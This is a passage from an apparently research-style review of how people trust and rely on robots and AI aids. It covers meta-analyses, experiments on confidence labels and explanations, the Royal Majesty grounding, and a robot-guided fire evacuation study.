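In the same set of studies, trust and reliance also moved together. Students who saw the aid make errors came to distrust even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid's performance didn't justify it. A researcher who measured both, but not the aid's accuracy, could have mistaken unjustified trust for an improvement.

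A later experiment with simulated drones shows that information can correct people's opinions while doing little to improve their work. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students each supervised four drones. Software labelled each target as friend or enemy, and the students could accept the label immediately or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. In half of the conditions, students learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every decision.

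Without this information, students with one faulty drone among their four trusted and checked all of them about equally. Students who had it correctly gave the faulty drone a lower trust rating on a questionnaire, but they identified targets only slightly more accurately than the uninformed students did.

Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. In the 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues, showing people how confident the robot was changed how they divided control with it, independently of how much they trusted it. Across the wider literature, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that the average correlation between trust and dependence was quite low. In experiments that varied a machine's reliability, trust ratings rose with reliability about twice as fast as dependence did.

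These results support Israelsen and Ahmed's view that designers should aim at behaviour, but attitudes are still worth measuring because they can explain behaviour. An armed ground robot called SWORD arrived in Iraq in 2007 fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field. According to Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, this was because malfunctions had made the robot move unexpectedly and soldiers did not trust it to be safe. A usage log would have shown that the robot was not used, but designers also had to know why before they could decide whether to fix it, explain it or withdraw it.

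Attitudes may also help to predict use before a product exists. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted whether people intended to use AI. However, people who intend to use a tool may not do so, or may use it badly.

### What the pooled studies show

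The usual starting point for research on trust in robots is a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which combined results across studies into average effects. They found 29 empirical studies, of which 10 supplied usable correlations and 11 usable experimental comparisons. They sorted the possible influences on trust into robot, human and environmental factors, and divided the robot factors into performance (such as reliability and false alarms) and attributes (such as appearance and personality).

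The table shows their averages. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship with trust, and 1 means a perfect one. The experimental effect, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

| Influence on trust | Average correlation | Studies | Average *d* | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, overall | 0.24 | 8 | 0.67 | 8 |
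| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Person | 0.09 | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |

A *d* of 0.71 is a substantial effect. It means the average person in the higher-trust group trusts the robot more than about 76% of people in the other group do. Performance ranks first in both columns.

The ranking is uncertain. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, as Hancock and colleagues point out. The correlation of 0.34 comes from five studies whose results differed widely, with chance accounting for only about 3% of the variation among them. The experimental figure for personal characteristics, −0.02, is even less reliable. It averages two experiments, which found effects of 0.01 and −0.88. The second would have to count for only about 3% of the total to produce that average, so one of the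 numbers may be a misprint. Hancock and colleagues say they have too few studies to conclude that people's characteristics don't matter.

Their 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues), covered more studies and found significant influences in all three groups. Robot factors still had more impact than human ones, according to a summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, which cites satisfaction with the interaction as a human factor that matters. That example is hard to interpret, because people may be satisfied with a robot because they already trust it.

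*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports that the update found a much stronger correlation of 0.60 between robot performance and trust, based on 66 studies. But in one place the paper says the update covered 69 studies with 7,769 participants, and in another it says 142 studies with 7,458 participants. The second pair of figures matches the sum of the rows in the paper's table, which would count a study more than once if it appeared in several rows. The correlation is in the same direction as in the earlier meta-analysis, but the exact figure needs checking against the original.

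The pattern for AI is similar. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. Reliability and human likeness were among the significant individual factors. In *Trust in AI*, a 2021 presentation of these results, Hancock called reliability "critical" but described the rigorous research on trust in AI as "threadbare". He also warned that the model could be used to increase trust "even in malevolent systems". The warning applies to every meta-analysis here, because they pool studies of what raises or lowers trust, and those studies usually don't establish whether the change was justified.

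*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) grouped studies by the kind of risk people faced. Studies concerned with the robot's performance were the most likely to show gains in trust, although only one of the paper's two statistical models of these risks was significant. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, a weaker link than many designers hope for.

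### Why performance weighs so heavily

People usually trust a machine to get something done, so its successes and failures are directly relevant to how much they trust it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change a machine's reliability partway through a task. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) reports the search-robot experiment mentioned earlier, in which people could choose how much control to give the robot. The researchers placed periods of low reliability at different points and varied the order in which participants met them. These drops affected participants' trust, as well as when and how often they switched between control modes.

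The drops also changed how well participants thought they had done. Desai and colleagues found that participants' own actions predicted trust better than the robot's performance did. People who keep taking over may see less of what the robot can do, as in the self-reinforcing loop that Lee and See describe. Or people who already distrust the robot may take over more. The analysis can't separate these two explanations, but it suggests that people judge a robot by how working with it went as well as by its error rate.

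Performance may also rank high because experimenters can vary it as much as they like. A researcher can compare a robot that always works with one that fails on every third attempt, but has little control over how much participants' personalities differ. A bigger contrast tends to produce a bigger effect, so performance might have looked much less important if the studies had compared robots that succeeded 99% and 95% of the time.

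The difference between a robot that succeeds at 99% of tasks and one that succeeds at 95% would have been harder to notice. A person who watches 20 tasks has an 82% chance of seeing no failures from the first robot and a 36% chance of seeing none from the second. Many users of the less reliable robot would therefore have seen no failures, like most users of the other.

A machine can also gain trust without performing better. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve two puzzles with a small talking robot in sessions of about 25 minutes. One version offered encouragement and help when a person seemed frustrated or stuck, while the other mostly answered questions. People trusted the encouraging version significantly more when spoken communication with the robot worked, but they did not do reliably better on the puzzles with it. This was a small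 pilot study, and the final groups were not fully random because some participants dropped out.

### Do failures cost more trust than successes earn?

People commonly believe that trust is slow to build and easy to lose. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) had people follow a robot's directions in a risky navigation task and found that trust fell significantly after one failure.

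Kalluri credits *Evolving Trust in Robots* with a ratio of about 1.50 between the trust lost through failures and the trust gained through successes, but that paper's abstract mentions no such ratio. Its stated aim was to identify what predicts trust, whereas calculating a ratio would require studies that measured trust before and after comparable successes and failures. The figure is too uncertain to rely on until someone can trace it to data.

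There is also reason to doubt that any single ratio could be right. Suppose a supervisor judges a robot by its record of nine successes in ten tasks, and so expects it to succeed 90% of the time. One more success raises this estimate to 10/11, or 91%. A failure lowers it to 9/11, or 82%, which is nine times as large a change. If the robot had succeeded only six times in ten, a failure would move the estimate 1.5 times as much as a success. At five in ten the two would count equally. In general,

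> effect of a failure / effect of a success = *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the success rate so far. People who update their opinions sensibly will therefore lose more trust from a failure than they gain from a success whenever the machine has mostly worked. A sharp drop does not show that they have overreacted. To show that, researchers would have to compare the drop with what the machine's record justified.

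Trust can rise overall even when each failure removes more trust than each success adds. If each success adds two points and each failure removes three, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time will gain 160 points and lose 60 over a hundred tasks. Similarly, in Kalluri's simulation, the ratio of losses to gains over whole runs was between 0.07 and 0.55. However, the simulated people may be a poor guide to real ones, because they ended up trusting an unreliable robot more than any other, although only about a third of its tasks succeeded.

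The timing of failures matters as well as their number. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006) found that people trusted an aid less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. In the studies behind *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, participants grew more tolerant of an AI system's errors as they became familiar with it. The dissertation adds that this tolerance may not always be appropriate, since users can also get used to errors that should worry them.

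### How far the findings generalize

Most of these experiments were short, and many took place in simulators. Heron and Lau note that trust studies have usually relied on questionnaires after brief, controlled sessions, often with robots that were scripted or operated by a hidden person. Such robots rarely mishear a question or pause awkwardly, but real robots do both, which probably affects trust. In Heron and Lau's pilot, the encouraging robot's advantage shrank as spoken communication broke down.

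Another problem is that trust involves having something to lose, which Shaw points out is hard to arrange in a laboratory. A student who misidentifies a simulated target loses a few points, so they may accept the machine's label just to get through the session, while a soldier with the same opinion of the machine would look at the photograph.

More realistic studies may also find smaller effects. *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of consumers' resistance to AI, reports that effects shrank as the studies came closer to real life. Hancock and colleagues measured trust in robots, so the same may not be true of their figures, but the finding is a reason to treat them as upper estimates.

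Results from one kind of machine may not carry over to another either. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* makes this point about fields such as automation and robotics, where people interact with the technology differently. The studies in the 2011 meta-analysis appeared between 1996 and 2010, and none involved an AI agent that spends hours on a task and then reports on its own work. Students are also unlike many of the people who will depend on these systems. The 2006 dissertation found that older adults could adjust their reliance to suit an aid's behaviour but took longer to do so, and a half-hour experiment could easily make them seem unable to adjust.

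## Do stated confidence and explanations improve reliance?

A machine's stated confidence can help people decide when to rely on its advice. People usually act on that confidence even when it is wrong, so it helps only to the extent that it is higher for good advice than for bad. Explanations have a weaker record, since they can make people agree with a machine more often without making them better at catching its mistakes.

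### Robots that report their confidence

In 2022, Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to test outcome assessment, the forecast a robot makes by simulating its own task. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could let it drive itself or take over and move it one square at a time. The map showed only the squares near the robot and those it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot onto a neighbouring square while it was driving itself.

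Every participant did some tasks without a confidence report and others in which the robot displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". For some participants, software computed the confidence label from 100 simulated runs. For the others, it picked one of five labels at random, to imitate a robot that assesses itself poorly. The researchers also varied the driving. One version of the robot followed its plan, while the other followed it only about half the time and otherwise moved at random.

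Participants aborted more tasks with computed reports than with no report, and fewer tasks failed. Their stated trust did not rise significantly. On the performance part of Ullman and Malle's questionnaire, ratings of the robot's capability rose slightly (p = 0.06) and ratings of its reliability hardly changed (p = 0.25). Good driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a conference paper that appears to describe the same study, nevertheless lists increased trust among its results.

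The evidence for fewer failures is weaker than Conlon and colleagues suggest. They call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, but their test statistic, 19.8 across 904 tasks, gives about 0.15, which is usually considered small. The full study covered 1,237 tasks, or about eight per participant, and the analysis appears to treat every task as independent. A careless participant who failed four tasks would then count as four independent failures, which would make the p-values unreliable. The analysis of the trust ratings seems to have the same problem.

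The test also compared successes, failures and aborts together. An aborted task can't fail, so failures may have fallen partly because participants aborted more often. Aborting is sensible when the robot is heading for a crater, but it wastes an attempt that would have reached the goal.

It is also unclear why the reports helped. Even a random message about difficulty might make people more careful. Comparing computed reports with random ones would have tested this, but Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their tests on failures and trust. The computed reports were also flawed because the simulations assumed that the robot would follow its plan. Participants whose robot often moved at random therefore seem to have received forecasts for a robot that drove much better than theirs. Accurate forecasts might have helped more.

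Israelsen and colleagues summarize an earlier study in which 255 online participants approved or cancelled deliveries by the doughnut truck. Participants earned a bonus when an approved delivery succeeded, received a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck, and received a light one for cancelling. Those who saw both the outcome assessment and the solver-quality score completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small increase in trust as a sign that people's expectations matched what the truck could do on a difficult task. But a display that merely reassured people could also produce a small increase. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to change the truck's ability and see whether trust changed with it.

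There is less evidence from real robots. Israelsen and colleagues cite Conlon and colleagues' event-triggered robot as a study with human participants and physical consequences, but the only supervisor in the demonstrations was Conlon, the first author. A later trial, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, had 21 people work with a live ground robot that updated its forecasts as it explored, to test whether the forecasts helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. The project's public description gives no results.

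### Who was driving?

The grid experiment also measured reliance directly, through what Conlon and colleagues call the control proportion:

> control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

It is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, it is 0.6.

Participants drove significantly more when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than when it reported anything better. This was the clearest effect of the reports, even though trust ratings had barely changed. But participants tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate. A random "very good" encouraged them to leave the robot in control just as a computed one did. The control proportion therefore shows that the reports influenced reliance, but not that they improved it.

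The measure also ignores when people take over. Suppose a participant lets the robot make 27 moves and uses the other 3 to steer it around the only crater. The control proportion is 0.8, which looks like heavy reliance, although the participant took over where it mattered. Another participant might drive by hand over 15 safe squares and then let the robot cross 15 dangerous ones. The control proportion is then 0, which looks more cautious even though this is a much worse way to use the robot.

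Participants still used automatic control for some tasks with poor forecasts. Conlon and colleagues suggest looking into a possible bias towards automation, but some of these choices may have been good judgement, given the scoring. Each task began with 5 points. Falling into a crater lost all 5, aborting lost 3, and each manual move lost 0.1. If the goal was 30 moves away, either driving there by hand or aborting would leave 2 points, so letting the robot drive was worthwhile whenever its chance of success was above 40%. A robot with a 45% chance would probably report "bad" confidence, because its confidence score also reflected how much reward it could lose in a crater, but letting it drive would still earn the participant 2.25 points on average.

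### Confidence that carries no information

Wolff (2022), in *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, studied a more complicated task. Sixty-six volunteers guided a robot through a collapsed building in Roblox, an online game platform, while an experimenter secretly played the robot. For each victim, the robot recommended either no action, a first-aid kit, a medical team or an evacuation. Participants knew it was right about 70% of the time. In one of two missions, it stated its confidence in each recommendation.

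The thesis's abstract reports higher trust with confidence information, but the difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.121). On a seven-point scale, average trust in the first mission was 5.34 with the information and 5.20 without it. In the second mission, it was 5.14 with the information and 5.09 without it. Participants accepted between 70% and 72% of the robot's recommendations in every condition.

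Wolff concludes that reliance was already well calibrated, because people accepted about as many recommendations as the robot got right. But the two rates can match even if people accept the wrong recommendations. Out of 100 recommendations, 70 of them correct:

| What the participant does | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a random 70 | 49 | 9 | 58 |
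| Accepts all 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Accepts exactly the correct 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The first and last participants have the same acceptance rate, and the first would do better by accepting everything. Wolff's reliance measure counts accepted recommendations whether or not they were correct, so both participants get the same score.

The confidence figures couldn't have helped participants choose anyway, because the experiment assigned the figures to victims at random. They averaged 70% over a mission, which matched the robot's accuracy, but a recommendation with high confidence was no more likely to be correct than one with low confidence. Participants could learn more from the building, since every wrong recommendation had a cause they could notice, such as fire or dust. The study is therefore a poor test of whether useful confidence information improves reliance.

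### When confidence is right and when it is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

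Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label "calibrated" if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. This is stricter than the usual meaning of calibration, because the label has to fit every answer. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had mismatched labels (high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one), and five had medium-confidence labels. Advice with calibrated labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with only 2 points for advice with mismatched labels.

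To see how people responded, the researchers compared harmful decisions with helpful ones. When the AI was right, they looked at people who had started with a wrong answer and either kept it (harmful) or adopted the AI's answer (helpful). When the AI was wrong, they looked at people who had started with the right answer and either abandoned it (harmful) or kept it (helpful). Values above 1 mean that harmful decisions were more common:

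| AI's answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.53 | 5.96 |
| Wrong | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Low stated confidence helped protect people from the AI's wrong answers, but it also led most people who needed the AI's correct answers to reject them.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match, but a simpler explanation is that they followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice. That would give good results when the confidence labels matched correctness and bad results when they didn't, even if participants never sensed a mismatch. Ratings of the AI's usefulness also fit this explanation. On a four-point scale, they were 0.61 points higher for high confidence than for low, but only 0.12 points higher for matched labels than for mismatched ones.

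The labels continued to influence participants even though they were barely informative overall, since eight pointed the right way and seven pointed the wrong way. Anyone who ignored the labels and accepted every AI answer would have been right half the time, almost twice as often as the people in the pilot. Too little reliance was at least as serious a problem for this group as too much.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order. If people happened to be more willing to change their minds on the eight puzzles with matched labels, that would have increased the difference. The experiment also compared a perfect signal with a perfectly backwards one. Real systems fall between the two, so their users should gain less than 20 points.

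### Matching the machine's confidence to the user's

Even when a machine's stated confidence is accurate, people may find it hard to combine with what they already believe. Human-aligned calibration, described earlier, requires that an outcome be no less likely when the person and the machine are both more confident in it. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with a card game.

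The game picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the machine's confidence and could revise their guess, winning or losing a point worth £0.12.

Suppose one pile has 50 red cards and another has 40, and the machine states a 69% chance of red for both. This is calibrated, because 69% of the cards in the two piles together are red, but it doesn't distinguish between the piles. The player's own sample of cards should help, but in the least aligned group the game skewed the sample so that the redder pile looked less red and the other looked redder. On average, a player would see about 54% red cards from the redder pile and 84% from the other. Players would therefore tend to be more confident betting on red when they had the worse pile for that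 bet.

Two other groups saw cards that were unskewed or skewed in the opposite direction, so their impressions were closer to the truth. Among players whose first guess was not the best available, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The machine's calibration error was lowest in the least aligned group, so better calibration can't explain the difference.

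The difference may still have causes other than alignment, because the researchers varied alignment by showing the groups different cards. They tried to allow for this by comparing players whose first guesses were equally good, but those players often faced different piles. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards skewed in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with adjusted machine confidence. The researchers based the adjustment on data from 302 additional people, which showed how often a card was red for each combination of the machine's confidence and a player's own.

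The adjustment reduced the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved players' final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when players had started with the best guess but weak otherwise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer adjustment or more data. Any such system would also have to ask users for their confidence before showing its own, which is easy in a card game but would burden someone making dozens of decisions an hour.

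### Labels, words and numbers

Designers must also decide how precisely to express confidence. Simple labels are easy to read, but people don't agree on what they mean. Fregosi and colleagues chose three labels over percentages partly because earlier research had treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium confidence in another. But a user who sees only "high confidence" doesn't learn about this disagreement or which percentages the designer counted as high.

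More labels don't necessarily lead to more distinct decisions. The robot in the grid experiment used five labels, but all the significant differences in control were between the two lowest and the three highest. Participants seem to have read the scale mainly as "take over" or "leave it alone". This is reasonable when there are only two courses of action and the stakes stay the same. If the consequences of failure become more serious, the user needs a higher chance of success, and a label that covers 75% to 100% is too broad. A short label with the number beside it would work in both cases, although Fregosi and colleagues leave such mixed displays to future research.

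Confidence stated in words has the same problem and is harder to standardize. Fregosi and colleagues' labels described the system in Italian as highly, moderately or slightly confident. People who had started with a wrong answer usually rejected a correct one labelled "slightly confident". Another designer might use the same phrase for answers with a 60% chance of being right, and readers would then reject many correct answers. The earlier research on matching a language model's wording to its confidence suggests that a hedge is most useful when the model uses it only for doubtful answers.

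Features of the text other than hedges can also affect how much readers trust it. In *CRiDiT*, a participant who used a chatbot for legal work said that wrong terminology had reduced their trust, although they suspected a translation problem. They may well have been right to trust it less, since precise terms matter in legal work. But if a model writes less well in some languages, readers may respond differently to the same statement of confidence in those languages.

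Trust may also depend on the medium. In an unplanned analysis, Wolff found that participants who saw the robot's confidence as a graphic trusted it more than those who read it as text, with average scores of 5.55 and 4.82. Without confidence information, text scored higher than graphics, at 5.56 and 4.80. The groups were small and the confidence figures were random, so these results are only a reason to test different formats.

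Fregosi and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that overstating an AI's confidence could sometimes improve people's accuracy. This is plausible where people reject too much good advice, as they did with the logic puzzles. But exaggeration also makes wrong answers more persuasive, and users who discover it have good reason to discount everything the system reports. Fregosi and colleagues warn against it where mistakes have serious consequences.

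### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Stated confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. An explanation gives reasons, which might let the user find a flaw that the machine missed. Israelsen and colleagues point out that some methods of explanation assume the machine can do its task and only has to justify each step. In self-assessment, the machine evaluates whether it can do the task at all.

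The apartment-pricing and camouflaged-soldier experiments described earlier suggest that explanations can fail to expose a machine's mistakes and can make people rely on it more than its performance justifies. In their review of the field, Fregosi and colleagues call this kind of result the "white-box paradox", where an explanation persuades people that wrong advice is reliable. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a misleading explanation makes people suspicious and leads them to reject correct advice.

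An explanation that only makes people more agreeable can still appear to work. Suppose people accept 70% of a machine's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85% and 65%. Whenever they reject an answer, they use their own, which is right 60% of the time. The final number of right answers out of 100 then depends on the machine:

| Machine's accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
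|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.4 | 79.4 |
| 50% | 59.0 | 57.5 |

In both rows, people catch fewer of the machine's mistakes when they see explanations. In the first row, the final result still improves because the machine is usually right, so agreeing with it more often leads to more correct decisions. Researchers who tested only an accurate machine and reported only the final score would conclude that explanations help people decide. To find out whether they do, researchers have to report separately how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

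For the same reason, more trust is not evidence that explanations improve reliance. Atf and Lewis found a correlation between explainability and trust, but it could arise whether explanations helped people judge the machine or merely impressed them.

Some results are more encouraging. Wolff describes a 2016 study by Wang and colleagues in which people worked with robots of different abilities. When a robot's abilities were limited, explanations that helped people make their decisions improved trust and performance. People who received only a confidence level felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although it had told them nothing about this, so a feeling of understanding is a poor measure of an explanation. Fregosi and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

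The results are probably mixed partly because explanations differ in how much they help people check an answer. If a legal assistant program cites a clause to support its conclusion, a lawyer can read the clause and see whether it supports the conclusion. If the program instead highlights the words that most influenced it, the lawyer still has to do the legal analysis to know whether the conclusion is right. A busy lawyer will probably skip that analysis and may take the highlighted words as a sign that the program has done it.

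Designers can also explain a machine's behaviour where mistakes matter most. Israelsen and colleagues discuss work by Huang and colleagues on "critical states", situations where a wrong action by the planner would have the worst consequences. A convoy supervisor could look at what the vehicle would do at the one junction where a wrong turn leads to capture, instead of reading explanations of fifty routine turns. This gives the supervisor a manageable amount to check. But the planner identifies critical states from its own goals and model, so it won't flag a dangerous junction if they leave out the danger.

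### Warnings that depend on the user

A fixed display shows careful and careless users the same information, whereas adaptive warnings, such as Okamura and Yamada's cues, appear only when someone seems to be relying on a machine too much or too little. The system has to compare the machine's chance of success on a task with the user's own. It warns users who rely on the machine when they are more likely to succeed themselves, and suggests leaving the machine in control if they take over when its chance is higher.

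One decision is weak evidence of whether a user overtrusts a machine. Suppose that, in cases where people should not rely on the machine, a careful user does so 20% of the time and an overtrusting user does so 90% of the time. A system that judged users on one such case would catch 90% of overtrusting users but also wrongly warn 20% of careful ones. If it instead warned only users who relied on the machine in three such cases out of three, it would wrongly warn fewer than 1% of careful users and still catch 73% of overtrusting ones. But each user it caught would already have made three bad decisions, which is acceptable for spelling suggestions but not for a convoy.

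Users may also have reasons for their behaviour that the system can't detect. A participant in *CRiDiT* wanted a chatbot's risk analysis to be as complete as possible but said, "I do not have the energy to read everything." Software that detected the skipped paragraphs could easily misclassify tiredness as overtrust. A warning that the chatbot makes errors would not help this person much, but a shorter answer might. *CRiDiT*'s estimates combined several factors, so they could show that a user's trust had changed but not what the user was reacting to.

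The system's estimate of the user's ability can also be wrong. The people who solved the logic puzzles would have done better by accepting every AI answer than by working alone, so a system based only on these averages would have encouraged them to accept more answers. That would have been good advice overall, but not on the ten puzzles that the AI got wrong. To do better, the system would have to identify which of its answers were doubtful, and if it could do that, it could have shown everyone accurate confidence labels instead.

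Adaptive warnings should therefore have to outperform simpler warnings, not just no warnings. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an experiment that makes this comparison. Participants supervised a real robot as it explored narrow passages and sometimes got stuck. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts based on a threshold, and one in which a learned policy determined when the robot asked for help. After an alert, participants could decide that the robot needed no help or place a waypoint to guide it out.

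People might do better with the learned policy than with no alerts only because the alerts make them look at the screen. If they also did better than with threshold alerts, that would be better evidence that the timing of alerts matters. Researchers would also need to count how often people stepped in when the robot could have recovered by itself, since a system that alerts its supervisor too often can prevent every failure and still leave the supervisor with most of the work.

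## What else do people take as reassurance?

Implicit assurances, which nobody designed to affect trust, can outweigh designed ones. They include a friendly face, a quick answer or a long time without an alarm. For example, in 1995 the officers of a cruise ship steered by a normal-looking map for a day and a half while a small warning stayed lit on another screen in the next room.

### A display that went on looking normal

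The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket the following night, about 17 nautical miles west of its planned route. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

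Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship sideways at about half a nautical mile an hour. The map on the bridge's main console still showed the ship on its route.

The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot's designers had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark, because they expected a GPS receiver with no satellite signal to send blank data or none at all.

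The autopilot had a louder alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate were more than 200 metres apart. But the autopilot's estimate also came from dead reckoning, using the same speed and heading instruments. Once the GPS receiver was doing the same calculation, the two positions agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm did not sound.

The officers had learned to depend on that alarm. On earlier voyages, poor GPS signals had usually set it off and made the map jump, so a steady map and a silent alarm seemed to mean a good signal. The NTSB compares this to "primary/backup inversion", in which people stop watching the main indicator because they expect a backup to warn them. But an alarm's silence is evidence only against faults that would trigger it, and this fault couldn't trigger the alarm.

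Other apparent confirmations came from the same faulty GPS receiver. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master had ordered, but they took the coordinates from the receiver. When the master checked the chart and the map on the console, both showed the ship on course. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and gave the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS twice that afternoon and found the two about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them.

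The map also affected how the officers interpreted what they saw outside. That evening, the chief officer detected a buoy on radar when and where he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. The glare of the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. Later, lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights and finally blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing. He had also told the master that he had seen the next buoy in the lanes, when in fact he hadn't seen it but had "checked the GPS and was on track".

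The normal-looking map was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him. The depth alarm was still set to zero, the setting for use in harbour. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, so the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed a second source.

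### Following a robot that has already failed

A long record of good service can explain the officers' trust, but people also follow machines with a bad record. Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire to study this and reported the results in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) also describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, without telling them the experiment's purpose. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each person to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

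While the participants were reading in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a fire alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot lit in red, with its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

Robinette told Georgia Tech that all the volunteers had followed the robot, but he told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 had, while two had waited beside it and three had left through the marked exit. The first account matches the paper's main experiment, in which all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half it had earlier guided badly. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller trials of different failures, and about 11 of them must have followed it to make up the 37. In some of these trials,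 the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still obeyed.

The experiment shows that a bad first impression did not stop people from following the robot. The impression may still have affected their trust, but when everyone follows, a researcher can't tell willing followers from reluctant ones. Following was also not obviously foolish in the main experiment, because the robot pointed to a real exit, and a person might reasonably assume that an emergency robot knows where the fire is even if it has trouble finding a conference room. Heading for the dark room is harder to defend.

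The same team had seen very different behaviour in earlier experiments on a computer screen. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) reports that people in those experiments lost a lot of trust in a robot after a single mistake. The team suggests that in the smoke, under time pressure, the robot became an authority figure. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner adds that people in emergencies tend to react to a robot without considering its performance, so researchers need to check simulations against realistic trials. But he also cites an evacuation experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

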